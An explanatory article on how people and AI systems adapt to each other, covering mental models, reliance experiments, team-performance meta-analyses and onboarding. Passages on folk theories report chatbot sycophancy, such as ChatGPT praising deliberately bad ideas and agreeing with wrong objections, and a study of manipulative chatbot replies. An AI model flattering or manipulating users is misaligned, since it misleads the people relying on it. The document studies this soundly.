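# How people and AI systems adapt to each other

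## The ways people and AI systems adapt to each other

In human-AI adaptation, people and AI systems change to suit each other through use. Someone who works with an AI tool for a few weeks learns what it does well, stops asking for what it gets wrong, rewords requests and rearranges the job around it. Some tools also collect data about the person and adjust their output to match. The subject spans human-computer interaction, robotics, psychology and machine learning, and much the same questions come up for a spelling corrector, a medical classifier, a prosthetic hand and a chatbot.

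### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the system stays fixed and the user learns. For example, a telephone menu may recognize only a dozen phrases and stay the same for years, while regular callers learn which words get them through to a person. Researchers disagree about when it is fair to leave all the adjustment to the user.

An adaptive system changes its own behavior to suit the user. For example, the recommender in an online bookshop uses what a customer has bought, viewed and rated to infer what to show next, with no extra effort from the customer.

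Users change an adaptable system deliberately, through settings or instructions. *Adaptive and Adaptable Systems* (Fischer, 2023) gives the example of AutoCorrect, the spelling feature in Microsoft Word. Fischer's research team once wrote to the Education and Human Resources (EHR) section of a US funding agency, and AutoCorrect changed "EHR" to "HER". Nobody on the team noticed, and the letter did not make a good impression. Word lets users edit a list of entries that override the automatic correction. In general, adaptable systems give users more control but require more effort from them, and the evidence on how to balance the two depends heavily on the task.

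In co-adaptation, a person and a machine both change in response to each other. A phone keyboard that learns its owner's vocabulary is close to an example. As its guesses improve, the owner types faster and more carelessly, and the keyboard then learns from that careless typing. The line between co-adaptation and adaptive systems is blurry because people never stop learning. For instance, an online bookshop's customer may avoid clicking on a title so that the shop doesn't keep suggesting similar ones. The term is most useful when neither side's changes make sense without the other's.

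### What the user has to learn

A mental model is a person's working picture of what a system does, how it works and when it fails. Knowing when it fails matters most for someone who takes advice from an AI system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) formalize this in *Beyond Accuracy*. They write the system's error boundary as a function *f*, which returns true for inputs the system handles correctly and false for those it gets wrong. The user's mental model is another function, *m*, which returns true for inputs on which the user trusts the system. Wherever *m* and *f* disagree, the user either accepts a wrong output or rejects a right one, and calibrated reliance means avoiding both mistakes.

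Bansal and colleagues ran a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers watched objects pass along an assembly line while an AI named Marvin recommended whether to mark each one as defective. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could also press a "compute" button, which supplied the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only for kinds of objects on which Marvin was right more than 80 percent of the time (0.04 × *p* exceeds 0.16 × (1 − *p*) only when *p*, the probability that Marvin is right, is above 0.8).

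In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. The researchers traced one worker's decisions. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones, and lost money again. The worker then learned about the blue ones, made another mistake on a red one, and finally worked out that color didn't matter. Most of the bad decisions came before round 45. On average, workers also got closer to the best possible play over time, though the researchers had dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, which probably makes the learning look a little smoother than it was.

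Marvin's boundary was easy to state, and the worker could see every feature that mattered, but real users often cannot see all the relevant information. A doctor may know that a patient skips medication, which is not in the electronic record, while the software has lab trends that the doctor has not looked at. *m* and *f* are then based on different information, so even a careful user may find the system's failures hard to predict.

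### The loop, and why its speed matters

The worker's progress is one half of a loop. The user acts on their current mental model of the system by accepting an answer, overriding it or phrasing a request in a certain way. The system responds, and the user revises the mental model if the response isn't what they expected. If the system is fixed, as Marvin was, the next round begins there. Otherwise, the system also takes the user's action as data and may change its own behavior, leaving the user's newly revised mental model out of date.

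People need feedback to revise their mental model of a system. Marvin's players got it in cash after every round, but ordinary use provides less. Fischer's team could not learn from the "HER" mistake until somebody spotted it. Noticing a mistake is not always enough, either. On another occasion, Fischer was driving a rental car whose navigation system advised leaving the freeway at every exit. The travelers knew the area, could not find a way to ask the system why, and shut it off. The rental agent later explained that a previous customer had switched on a "do not use freeways" option deep in the menus. The travelers could tell that their mental model was wrong, but nothing in the system's responses showed them how to fix it.

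The two sides also learn at different rates. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) distinguish a fast loop, in which a system senses its surroundings and acts within seconds, from a slow loop, in which outcomes accumulate and both parties change their habits. They imagine a factory aisle that workers share with delivery robots. Within a shift, a robot learns to leave more room around a technician who cuts corners. Across shifts, it learns from operators who keep waving it aside. Over months, the operators learn where the robots give way and start to rely on it, which is a hazard if a robot later behaves differently.

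Speed can change where the pair ends up, as well as how soon it gets there. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, demonstrated this with a very plain task. Each person used a mouse or touchscreen to set a number, *h*, while an algorithm set another number, *m*, out of sight. A bar on the screen showed the person's cost, which depended on both numbers, and the person's job was to keep the bar as small as possible. The algorithm had a cost of its own:

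½*m*² − *hm* + *h*²

It reduced this cost by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting *m* in the direction that lowered the cost. The slope with respect to *m* is *m* − *h*, so each adjustment moves *m* toward *h*, at a rate the experimenters chose.

When the rate is very slow, *m* hardly moves while the person experiments, so the person finds the best *h* for the current *m*. Play settles at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing alone. When the rate is fast, *m* follows *h* almost at once, so the person is in effect choosing both numbers and can shrink the bar further by settling at a different point. That point is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (here the human) leads and the other reacts. Chasnov and colleagues tested seven rates on 20 people, changing nothing else. The group's choices matched the Nash equilibrium at the slowest rate and the Stackelberg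 equilibrium at the fastest.

A quick machine was good for people in that experiment, but a different learning method was not. With 20 other participants, the algorithm set *m* as a multiple of *h*, tried two slightly different multiples in paired trials, and shifted toward whichever gave the lower machine cost. After repeated adjustments, the participants arrived at the machine's best outcome, which was worse for them, although each was still responding sensibly to the bar on the screen. The task, with one number and one bar, was much simpler than using a writing assistant or a wheelchair, but it shows that a person who adapts well to a learning machine does not necessarily come out ahead.

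### What people and AI achieve together

If people calibrated their reliance perfectly, a person advised by an AI would never do worse than the better of the two alone, but in practice the pair usually does. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a preregistered meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. The paper measured the gaps with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

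Combinations of people and AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the measures in these experiments, letting the stronger party work alone would have been better on average.

The average hides a split. Where people were the stronger party, adding the AI produced a real gain over both (*g* = 0.46); where the AI was stronger, adding the person produced a loss (*g* = −0.54). One study in the collection used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks, two of which show the pattern well:

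| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who judge hotel reviews little better than chance would lack this ability, so their interventions would worsen the AI's results. This is a hypothesis, since the meta-analysis did not measure people's mental models, but it fits the fact that people made the final decision in over 95 percent of the systems. Results were better on tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, than on tasks in which they chose among options, but the gain on creative tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero (*g* = 0.19).

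Most of those experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. The same three researchers have since built a pipeline of AI agents that finds and analyzes new studies of generative AI as they appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes the October 2026 run, which covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). Results varied enormously between studies, the human checks on the agents' work were small, and the pipeline includes only peer-reviewed papers, which lag behind the newest models. Even so, the pattern was the same as in the earlier experiments, and almost none of the studies overlapped. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts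 of the job, but the researchers treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, not as an established cause.

### How little of the research is mutual

Experiments like these mostly observe people before much adaptation can happen. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, 23 used single-shot designs in which neither side adapts. Another 12 documented people adapting to the AI, and 8 had the AI adapt to people. Only 7 dealt with mutual adaptation, including a procedure in which people and a classifier teach each other to sort messages, and an AI mediator whose draft statements changed along with the group's opinions. Only 11 of the 50 followed anyone beyond a single episode. The reviewers chose works to cover the range of mechanisms rather than to count every study, so the proportions are rough. The shortage of long studies is still a serious gap, because a slow loss of skill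 or a growing dependence cannot show up in a single session.

*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) classed 69 of 82 papers as two-way, but it had searched for terms such as "co-adaptation", which favored two-way work. More usefully, it found that researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and that "co-" sometimes means "mutual" and sometimes only "collaborative". "Mutual adaptation" was the most common label, but some work with that label was one-sided, such as a prosthetic hand that learns to recognize its wearer's muscle signals. Fifteen of the studies had fewer than ten participants.

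Research can be labeled co-adaptation even when it involves no people. *Co-Alignment* (2025) reports a 46 percent improvement in "synergy" when humans and AI adapt to each other, but its tests used surrogates in place of human subjects, so the result is about two pieces of software. Readers can check whether a study claiming co-adaptation measured changes in both the person and the machine, and showed that each responded to the other.

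AI alignment ordinarily means getting a system's behavior to match human intentions and values. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed just over 400 papers and proposed that the field also study "aligning humans to AI", meaning the changes in thinking and behavior that help people understand, critique, collaborate with and adapt to AI. This is less sinister than the phrase sounds, because the definition includes critique. A user who learns to catch a system's errors is as well aligned, in this sense, as one who learns to prompt it. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen and Pataranutaporn, 2025) keeps this emphasis, describing people as critically engaging with AI while evolving alongside it. However, the 2024 review found many studies on explaining an AI's individual decisions and far fewer on teaching people the general skills to use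 and judge AI systems.

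## Finding out what users believe about an AI system

A designer has to find out what a user's mental model contains before correcting it. Many people have never put theirs into words. Researchers can ask them to explain the system or to predict what it will do, and a person may do well on one and badly on the other.

### Asking people to explain

Interviews work better when people have just done something with the system. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people in the United States went through the steps of booking a New York hotel with Google's Gemini, which searched through Google Hotels, and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which searched through Expedia. They then drew a diagram of where they thought their data had gone while thinking aloud, and the interviewers asked which parts worried them and where they would want more control.

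Drawing a diagram of an AI system makes people decide which companies to include. In a study by Wang and colleagues, all 21 participants described their data passing to ChatGPT and then to Expedia, and none included OpenAI. With Gemini, nine left Google out. Four thought Gemini did most of the work and passed details to Google, four thought Gemini was an interface through which Google did the work, and four treated the two as the same. Participants trusted ChatGPT more overall, which Wang and colleagues link to their simpler picture of it.

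People who have never thought about data flows will still draw them when asked, so a diagram may show an idea that someone formed only during the session. The setting also affects the answers. In pilot sessions, the chatbots replied so inconsistently to participants' own requests that the researchers supplied the prompts instead. This made the interviews comparable, but participants no longer used the chatbots in their own way.

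Public posts show what people say when no interviewer is asking. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) used 73 search terms related to flattery to collect 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. But such data includes only people who care enough to post, and nobody can ask them what they meant.

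Usage logs record behavior directly. For *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 36 undergraduates donated 10,536 messages from over a year of use. Such logs show when a student reworded a request or gave up, but not what the student thought had gone wrong.

### Asking people to predict

A prediction test compares a user's mental model of a system with the system itself. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer sets of 12 trivia questions. Some workers also estimated how many questions an AI system had answered correctly, while others estimated this for another person. Without feedback, workers estimated on average that the AI had answered 3.0 more questions correctly than they had, and that another person had answered 0.8 more. Estimates like these are easy to collect, but they don't show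 which questions a worker expects the AI to miss.

Researchers can also infer beliefs from choices, as Bansal and colleagues did when workers accepted or overrode Marvin, the AI on the assembly line. But choices also depend on the stakes. If accepting Marvin's recommendation could gain a worker 4 cents or lose them 16, a worker who overrode it may still have thought it was 75 percent likely to be right.

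People can also predict well for the wrong reasons. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, describe a participant who decided that a social media feed put shorter posts first. She predicted its rankings with 87 percent accuracy, but the algorithm used a formula based on likes, retweets and views. Her theory would fail as soon as short posts stopped scoring well on that formula. A prediction test alone would not reveal this weakness, so it is worth also asking users to explain their predictions.

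### What made Marvin's errors learnable

Bansal and colleagues varied how simple the rule behind Marvin's errors was, how strictly the errors followed it, and how many features each object had. They hired 25 workers for each version. The software decided at random which kinds of objects counted as defective, so workers could not learn to do the inspection themselves and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin failed.

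Scores were higher when one kind of object caused the errors (such as red squares) than when two kinds did (such as red squares and small circles). Different workers got equivalent rules with different features, in case color was easier to notice than size. When only one kind of object caused the errors, describing it with more features (small red squares instead of all red squares) raised scores, even though this made the rule longer, because the errors were more specific.

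Scores generally fell as the number of visible features grew, perhaps because each failure then had more possible explanations. If Marvin fails on a small red circle, the cause could be any one of the three features or any combination of them, which makes seven possible rules. With five features there are 31.

Randomness hurt learning most when it affected both the objects that fit the rule and those that didn't. In the version without randomness, Marvin failed on every object that fit the rule and on no others. In two versions with some randomness, it failed on 85 or 70 percent of the objects that fit, and on no others. The share of workers making the best choice rose over time in all three, though randomness made Marvin harder to learn. In the last version, Marvin failed on 85 percent of the objects that fit the rule and 15 percent of the rest. The share making the best choice stayed close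 to half and hardly improved.

The payoffs may explain part of that failure. When Marvin never failed on objects outside the rule, accepting its advice on them earned 4 cents every time. When it failed on 15 percent of them, accepting earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). A worker who gave up on learning the boundary and always pressed "compute" therefore lost very little, and the errors also made the boundary harder to learn.

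The experiments show that two systems with the same accuracy can produce different results for the team. Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers consider a slightly less accurate model if people can more easily learn when it makes errors. This is sensible advice, although a real classifier's errors may not follow a rule as short as "red squares".

### Predicting a complex algorithm

Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict even a very complicated system if the idea they need to predict it is simple. They propose that this idea must be *available* (it comes readily to mind), *compact* (people can hold it as a single concept) and *aligned* (the person and the algorithm apply it in the same way). For example, most people could predict whether a large language model would label a post as political without knowing anything about how the model works.

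To test this, the researchers showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts from X, formerly Twitter. One of 25 algorithms had ranked each feed, and participants got no explanation of the algorithm. They practiced with feedback, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

People averaged 85 percent on the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54 percent on the other twenty. They scored 79.6 percent on the hardest of the five and 61.6 percent on the easiest of the twenty. Two of the five used a language model to rate how factual or how well written each post was. A much simpler algorithm, which ranked posts by their proportion of commas, was nearly unpredictable because hardly anyone thought of commas.

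The researchers themselves classified the algorithms, some of which were contrived. Each test also paired a very highly ranked post with a very low-ranked one, which probably made the predictions easier than in an ordinary feed. Even so, the gap between the two groups is too large to dismiss.

Most participants failed to work out how their algorithm ranked content. Only 133 described it correctly or nearly so, but those whose descriptions matched it completely could apply them well, predicting 97.5 percent of the rankings. When the algorithm did not use likes, replies or other engagement, 44 percent of participants still thought it did.

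Popowski and colleagues note that predicting a system's errors is a different task from predicting its outputs. Suppose someone predicts a toxicity filter's decisions by judging for themselves whether each post is toxic. Their predictions will be right whenever the filter agrees with them and wrong on every post they think it misjudges. People can therefore predict most of a system's outputs without predicting any of its errors.

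### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

Marvin did one job, but people use the same chatbot for many. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people do ten rounds of each of three tasks with the same simulated assistant. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel planning and 90 percent on questions about pictures. In each round, participants either answered for themselves or delegated to the AI. They then saw the correct answer and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time.

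At the start of each task, they also said how their rating would change if the AI's next answer was right, and if it was wrong. This shows how firmly they held their starting belief. The researchers compared the actual changes with the size of step that Bayes' rule prescribes:

(*f* − *m*) / (*n* + *t*)

Here *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the Bayesian estimate so far, *t* is the number of answers seen, and *n* is how many past answers the starting belief counts as. For example, if someone starts at 60 percent and says a correct answer would move them to 64 percent, *n* is 9, since (1 − 0.6) / (9 + 1) = 0.04.

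Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the formula prescribed based on their own earlier answers (a ratio of 0.52). Many of those answers were too inconsistent for the strictest analysis, which covered 3,430 updates, but looser analyses gave ratios of 0.47 to 0.49.

Beliefs also carried over. For every 10 points higher that someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a bias, since a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. That seems a little harsh, because participants used the same assistant throughout, and doing well at one job is at least weak evidence of doing well at another. In this study, though, success at one task was no evidence of success at another, and participants acted on their beliefs. In a model with both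 factors, a 10-point rise in belief in the AI raised the odds of delegating by about 21 percent, while a 10-point rise in self-confidence lowered them by about 14 percent.

### Folk theories of chatbots

Users can't inspect how a commercial chatbot works, so they build folk theories, including some about why it makes mistakes. Rapp, Di Caro and Di Lodovico (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 until it gave nonsensical answers. People with a computer science background or long experience of language models saw an error. Novices saw the model acting on its own, and some participants who had seen it as a polite helper came to see it as alien or even hostile. Someone who sees an error can keep using the chatbot and check its next answer, but it is less clear how to respond to a chatbot that seems to have intentions.

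Users also have theories about why chatbots flatter them. Some Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues blamed training, saying that the people who rate a model's answers prefer ones that agree with them. Others thought OpenAI had deliberately made ChatGPT agreeable to keep people engaged, and one cited published instructions telling an earlier model to match the user's tone. Others blamed users for giving the chatbot opinions to mirror or for rewarding praise. More than one of these explanations could be true. The tone instruction is weak evidence of a plan to flatter, because a company could want natural conversation without wanting constant praise.

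Some users ran tests. One startup founder pitched deliberately bad ideas to ChatGPT, and it supported them all. This is a good way to detect flattery, but it can't show where the flattery comes from, because all these theories predict the same result.

The posters were also people who had noticed the problem. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 people compared manipulative chatbot replies with neutral ones. They readily spotted false claims of authority and signs of a commercial agenda, but often missed flattery or took it for ordinary chatbot manners. When asked who was responsible for the manipulation, they variously named companies, the model and users.

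Experts have folk theories too. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, finds them among researchers and in publishers' policies, and gives the truth in each along with a better question to ask:

| Misconception | What is true in it | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Training starts with predicting the next piece of text | What can the whole product do, including its tools? |
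| It gives the average of the internet | It learns patterns from a huge body of text | Do other prompts or settings change the output? |
| It only copies its training data | It sometimes repeats passages word for word | Is this particular output a copy? |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Chats don't change the model as they happen, but the product may store them | Where does the product keep information, and how does it reuse it? |
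| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do add separate filters | What changes if the filters stay and the training goes? |
| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | It does many tasks well without a human-like mind | Which tasks does it do reliably? |

Lin's taxonomy is a conceptual argument, so it doesn't show how common each belief is. The last row is more contested than the others because philosophers disagree about what understanding requires. The row on memory is the most useful for privacy. A chatbot can lose access to a conversation when a new one begins while the company keeps a copy, and a user who leaves the company out of the diagram has no place in it to show that copy.

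### Whether use alone corrects a mental model

Some evidence suggests that people can learn a system's limits just by using it. Marvin's workers improved with practice. When Kelly and colleagues showed workers the actual scores after each set of questions, the workers quickly adjusted their estimates over the first four to six sets. But these workers got immediate, reliable feedback, and after 16 sets they still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 questions above equally accurate people.

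Feedback can also make a theory vaguer instead of improving it. More than 50 of Popowski and colleagues' participants added features to their theory after practice questions proved it wrong. One ended up believing that the ranking had something to do with views, retweets, the date and whether a post mentioned Trump or Biden. Such a theory is almost impossible to disprove, because some combination of the features will fit nearly any result.

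With chatbots, much of the feedback comes from the chatbot itself. Ammari and colleagues found that apologies from ChatGPT predicted increased use more strongly than any kind of completed task did. But one Reddit user complained that ChatGPT agreed with every objection, even when the objection was wrong. Someone who takes such an apology as confirmation may become more confident in a mistake. Students who showed frustration or kept revising their prompts were more likely to stop using ChatGPT, and so to stop learning about it.

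Experienced users interpreted nonsense as an error more often than novices did, but this comparison can't show that experience was the cause, because some of the experienced users had studied computer science. Using a system seems to correct people's mental models of it when its errors follow a stable pattern and they soon find out the right answer. Without those conditions, [training](#) may be needed.

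### When a rough theory is good enough

Users probably can't form an accurate mental model of everything a general-purpose chatbot can do. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, the assistant's average accuracy was 60 percent, which matched its accuracy on travel planning but was 30 points off for each of the other tasks. A user would need a separate belief about each kind of work, and a new version of the system could make any of those beliefs out of date. It is more realistic to form an accurate model of how well the chatbot does one task, especially if the user does that task often and can check the results.

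A mental model only has to be good enough for the decisions that depend on it, so small errors matter most near the point where the decision changes. Marvin's workers did best by accepting advice that was more than 80 percent likely to be right. A worker who put the chance at 85 percent would still have made the right choice if it was really 99 percent, but would have lost money if it was really 75.

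The same theory can also be good enough for one purpose and not for another. As Popowski and colleagues point out, someone who browses a feed for fun needs only a rough idea of how it ranks posts. Someone who posts about past self-harm to find others in recovery may need to know exactly what the platform treats as inappropriate. Likewise, a user's theory of a chatbot can leave out OpenAI without harm when the user is comparing hotels, but the omission matters once the chatbot asks for a credit card number.

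## Teaching people when to rely on an AI tool

Onboarding teaches people about a particular AI tool before or as they start to use it. The workers who used Marvin didn't need onboarding because they learned the right answer after every decision. But a radiologist may wait months to find out whether a scan showed cancer, and may never find out for some patients.

Training people when to rely on an AI tool takes four steps: find out what users need to know, find the kinds of input on which the AI does better or worse than they do, teach users about these inputs with examples and feedback, and test how they respond to right and wrong outputs. AI literacy courses more broadly teach general knowledge and skills for using and judging AI systems.

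### What pathologists wanted to know

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer diagnosis. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted information about the system's known strengths and limitations, what they called its subjective point of view, and what its developers had designed it to optimize.

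They compared this to asking a colleague for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to choose the more severe of two grades can allow for that. An AI system trained on one hospital's diagnoses may have a similar tendency, but a new user won't have learned this from experience.

Interviews can show what people want to know about an AI tool, but not whether knowing it improves their decisions. Developers also need data on where users and the AI make mistakes.

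### Finding where people rely on the AI wrongly

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search for such places. In their main task, people decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, with advice from an image-recognition system.

The researchers first had 25 people do the task alone and with the AI, without any lessons. For each photograph, the researchers then knew the right answer, the AI's answer, people's answers when working alone, and whether people chose to use the AI's answer, which showed their existing habits.

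Next, a model called CLIP turned each photograph into a list of numbers, placing similar photographs close together. A region is a neighborhood of similar photographs, defined by a center *c*, a radius *γ* and a set of weights *w* that determine how much each number counts. A photograph with the list *e* and the AI output *a* belongs to the region if

‖*w* ∘ ((*e*, *a*) − *c*)‖ < *γ*

where ∘ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. Because the AI's output is part of the definition, the algorithm can treat photographs in which the AI sees a traffic light differently from similar ones in which it doesn't.

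Each region comes with a rule, either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it. The algorithm looks for the regions and rules with the largest gain:

gain = errors from following current habits − errors from following the rule

Suppose a region has 100 photographs, people's habits lead to 30 errors, and the AI is wrong on 12. The rule "use the AI" has a gain of 18. If people already used the AI on every photograph, the gain would be zero and teaching them the rule would waste their time. The algorithm therefore searches for regions where people's habits need correcting, which are not always the regions where the AI is weakest.

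The algorithm adds one region at a time and recalculates the gain after each. It also limits how small or large a region can be, and favors regions in which the same choice is best for most examples. Otherwise, it could produce rules too narrow to be worth learning or too unreliable to follow.

### Describing the regions in words

People can't learn a region from a list of numbers, so Mozannar and colleagues had a large language model describe each region in words. They used a model because, in earlier work by some of the same researchers, participants wrote their own descriptions and only half got them right. Those who did performed significantly better.

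The model receives captions of 15 examples from inside the region and 5 from outside, and writes a short description that separates them. The algorithm then looks for two counterexamples, the outside example that fits the description best and the inside example that fits it worst. It adds both to the lists, and the model writes a new description.

One region contained highways at night with no cars. The first description didn't mention that the highways were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The algorithm then found a busy city street at night that fit this description but lay outside the region, and after two rounds the description specified an uncongested highway. In a separate test on photographs containing apples, the model wrote "fruit" when it was given only examples from inside the region, and "apple" when it was also given examples from outside.

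The method was worse at finding regions than at describing them. When the researchers planted artificial regions in the road photographs, the algorithm's regions scored 0.02 on a scale where 0 is no better than random grouping and 1 is a perfect match. The score on exam questions was higher, at 0.17, but still low. A region can be useful without exactly matching a planted one, but developers should check the regions before teaching them to people.

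### Teaching the regions

All participants first saw a card with basic facts about the AI, including its training data, average accuracy and accuracy on particular kinds of photograph. For example, the AI was right on 90 percent of photographs with more than five traffic lights, but only 62 percent of those with one to four.

Each lesson then covered one region. Participants judged a photograph from that region, optionally using the AI's answer, and learned whether they and the AI were right. Next, they saw the region's description, the recommended action, how accurate people and the AI were there, and a gallery of more examples. At the end, they repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

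About 50 people in each condition then judged 20 photographs. Some also saw the region's recommendation on screen while deciding. The researchers repeated most of this with multiple-choice exam questions, for which GPT-3.5 supplied an answer and a one-sentence explanation.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
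| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI and recommendations, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons improved accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (*p* = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests) but made no difference on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was so much better than the participants that there was little to correct, and that its explanations often showed when an answer was uncertain.

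Another group had simpler lessons on traffic lights, with feedback but no descriptions, based on regions from a different algorithm. They scored 80.4 percent, which was not reliably better than having no lessons. But the 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of lesson could also be due to chance. The study is decent evidence that practice with feedback can help, and weaker evidence that the new regions and descriptions were responsible for the improvement.

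### Testing right and wrong outputs separately

A rise in average accuracy can hide a greater willingness to accept wrong outputs. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and that people are right 60 percent of the time whenever they reject its answer and decide for themselves. Training then makes them more willing to accept its answers:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 50 | 75 |
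| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Right final decisions, of 100 | 77 | 81 |

Before training, people accept 50 correct outputs. They then answer correctly themselves in 18 of the 30 cases where they rejected a correct output and in 9 of the 15 where they rejected a wrong one, for a total of 77 correct answers. After training, they accept 75 correct outputs and answer correctly themselves in 3 cases where they rejected a correct output and 3 where they rejected a wrong one, for a total of 81. Average accuracy rises by four points, but people accept three times as many wrong outputs.

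The training also makes people more vulnerable if the AI gets worse. It raised their accuracy from 85 to 97.5 percent when the AI was right, but lowered it from 45 to 15 percent when the AI was wrong. If those rates stay the same, the training helps only while the AI is right in more than about 71 percent of cases. A hospital that started using the tool on a different group of patients could lose the benefit without noticing.

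*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends reporting how people respond to right AI outputs separately from how they respond to wrong ones. It bases this on three studies, whose results varied by task. On questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, people were most likely to agree with right answers and to recover from wrong ones when they saw explanations from a language model. On a set of reasoning puzzles, seeing the AI's answer improved accuracy, but adding an explanation only made people more confident.

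A good AI may make too few mistakes in a short test to show whether people catch them, so evaluators often have to insert some. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

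### Physicians trained in AI

Two randomized trials in Pakistan tested physicians who had already received AI training. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), 58 physicians worked through up to six written cases in 75 minutes. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6 percent. The paper concludes that physicians need AI education, but every participant had received it, so the trial measured the benefit of access to the model. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

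The other trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), studied 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations on six cases, and the other half could consult versions with errors the researchers had added to three of the six. About 70 percent of each group chose to consult them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

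Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for those given flawed advice. The adjusted difference, averaged over all six cases, was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points.

The researchers attribute the difference to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. That is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison group also had good advice on the same three cases. A physician who spotted and ignored every error would still have lacked that advice, which seems to help a lot, judging by the trial of access. A third group with no AI advice would have separated the two effects.

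The trial also had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm. But physicians who had finished 20 hours of training, including practice in critical evaluation, still did much worse when the advice was wrong.

### Prompt training for consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) compared trained and untrained people. The researchers randomly assigned 758 management consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it effectively. About half developed ideas for a new shoe, which GPT-4 could do well. The others had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, which GPT-4 tended to get wrong. The spreadsheet for this second task looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer.

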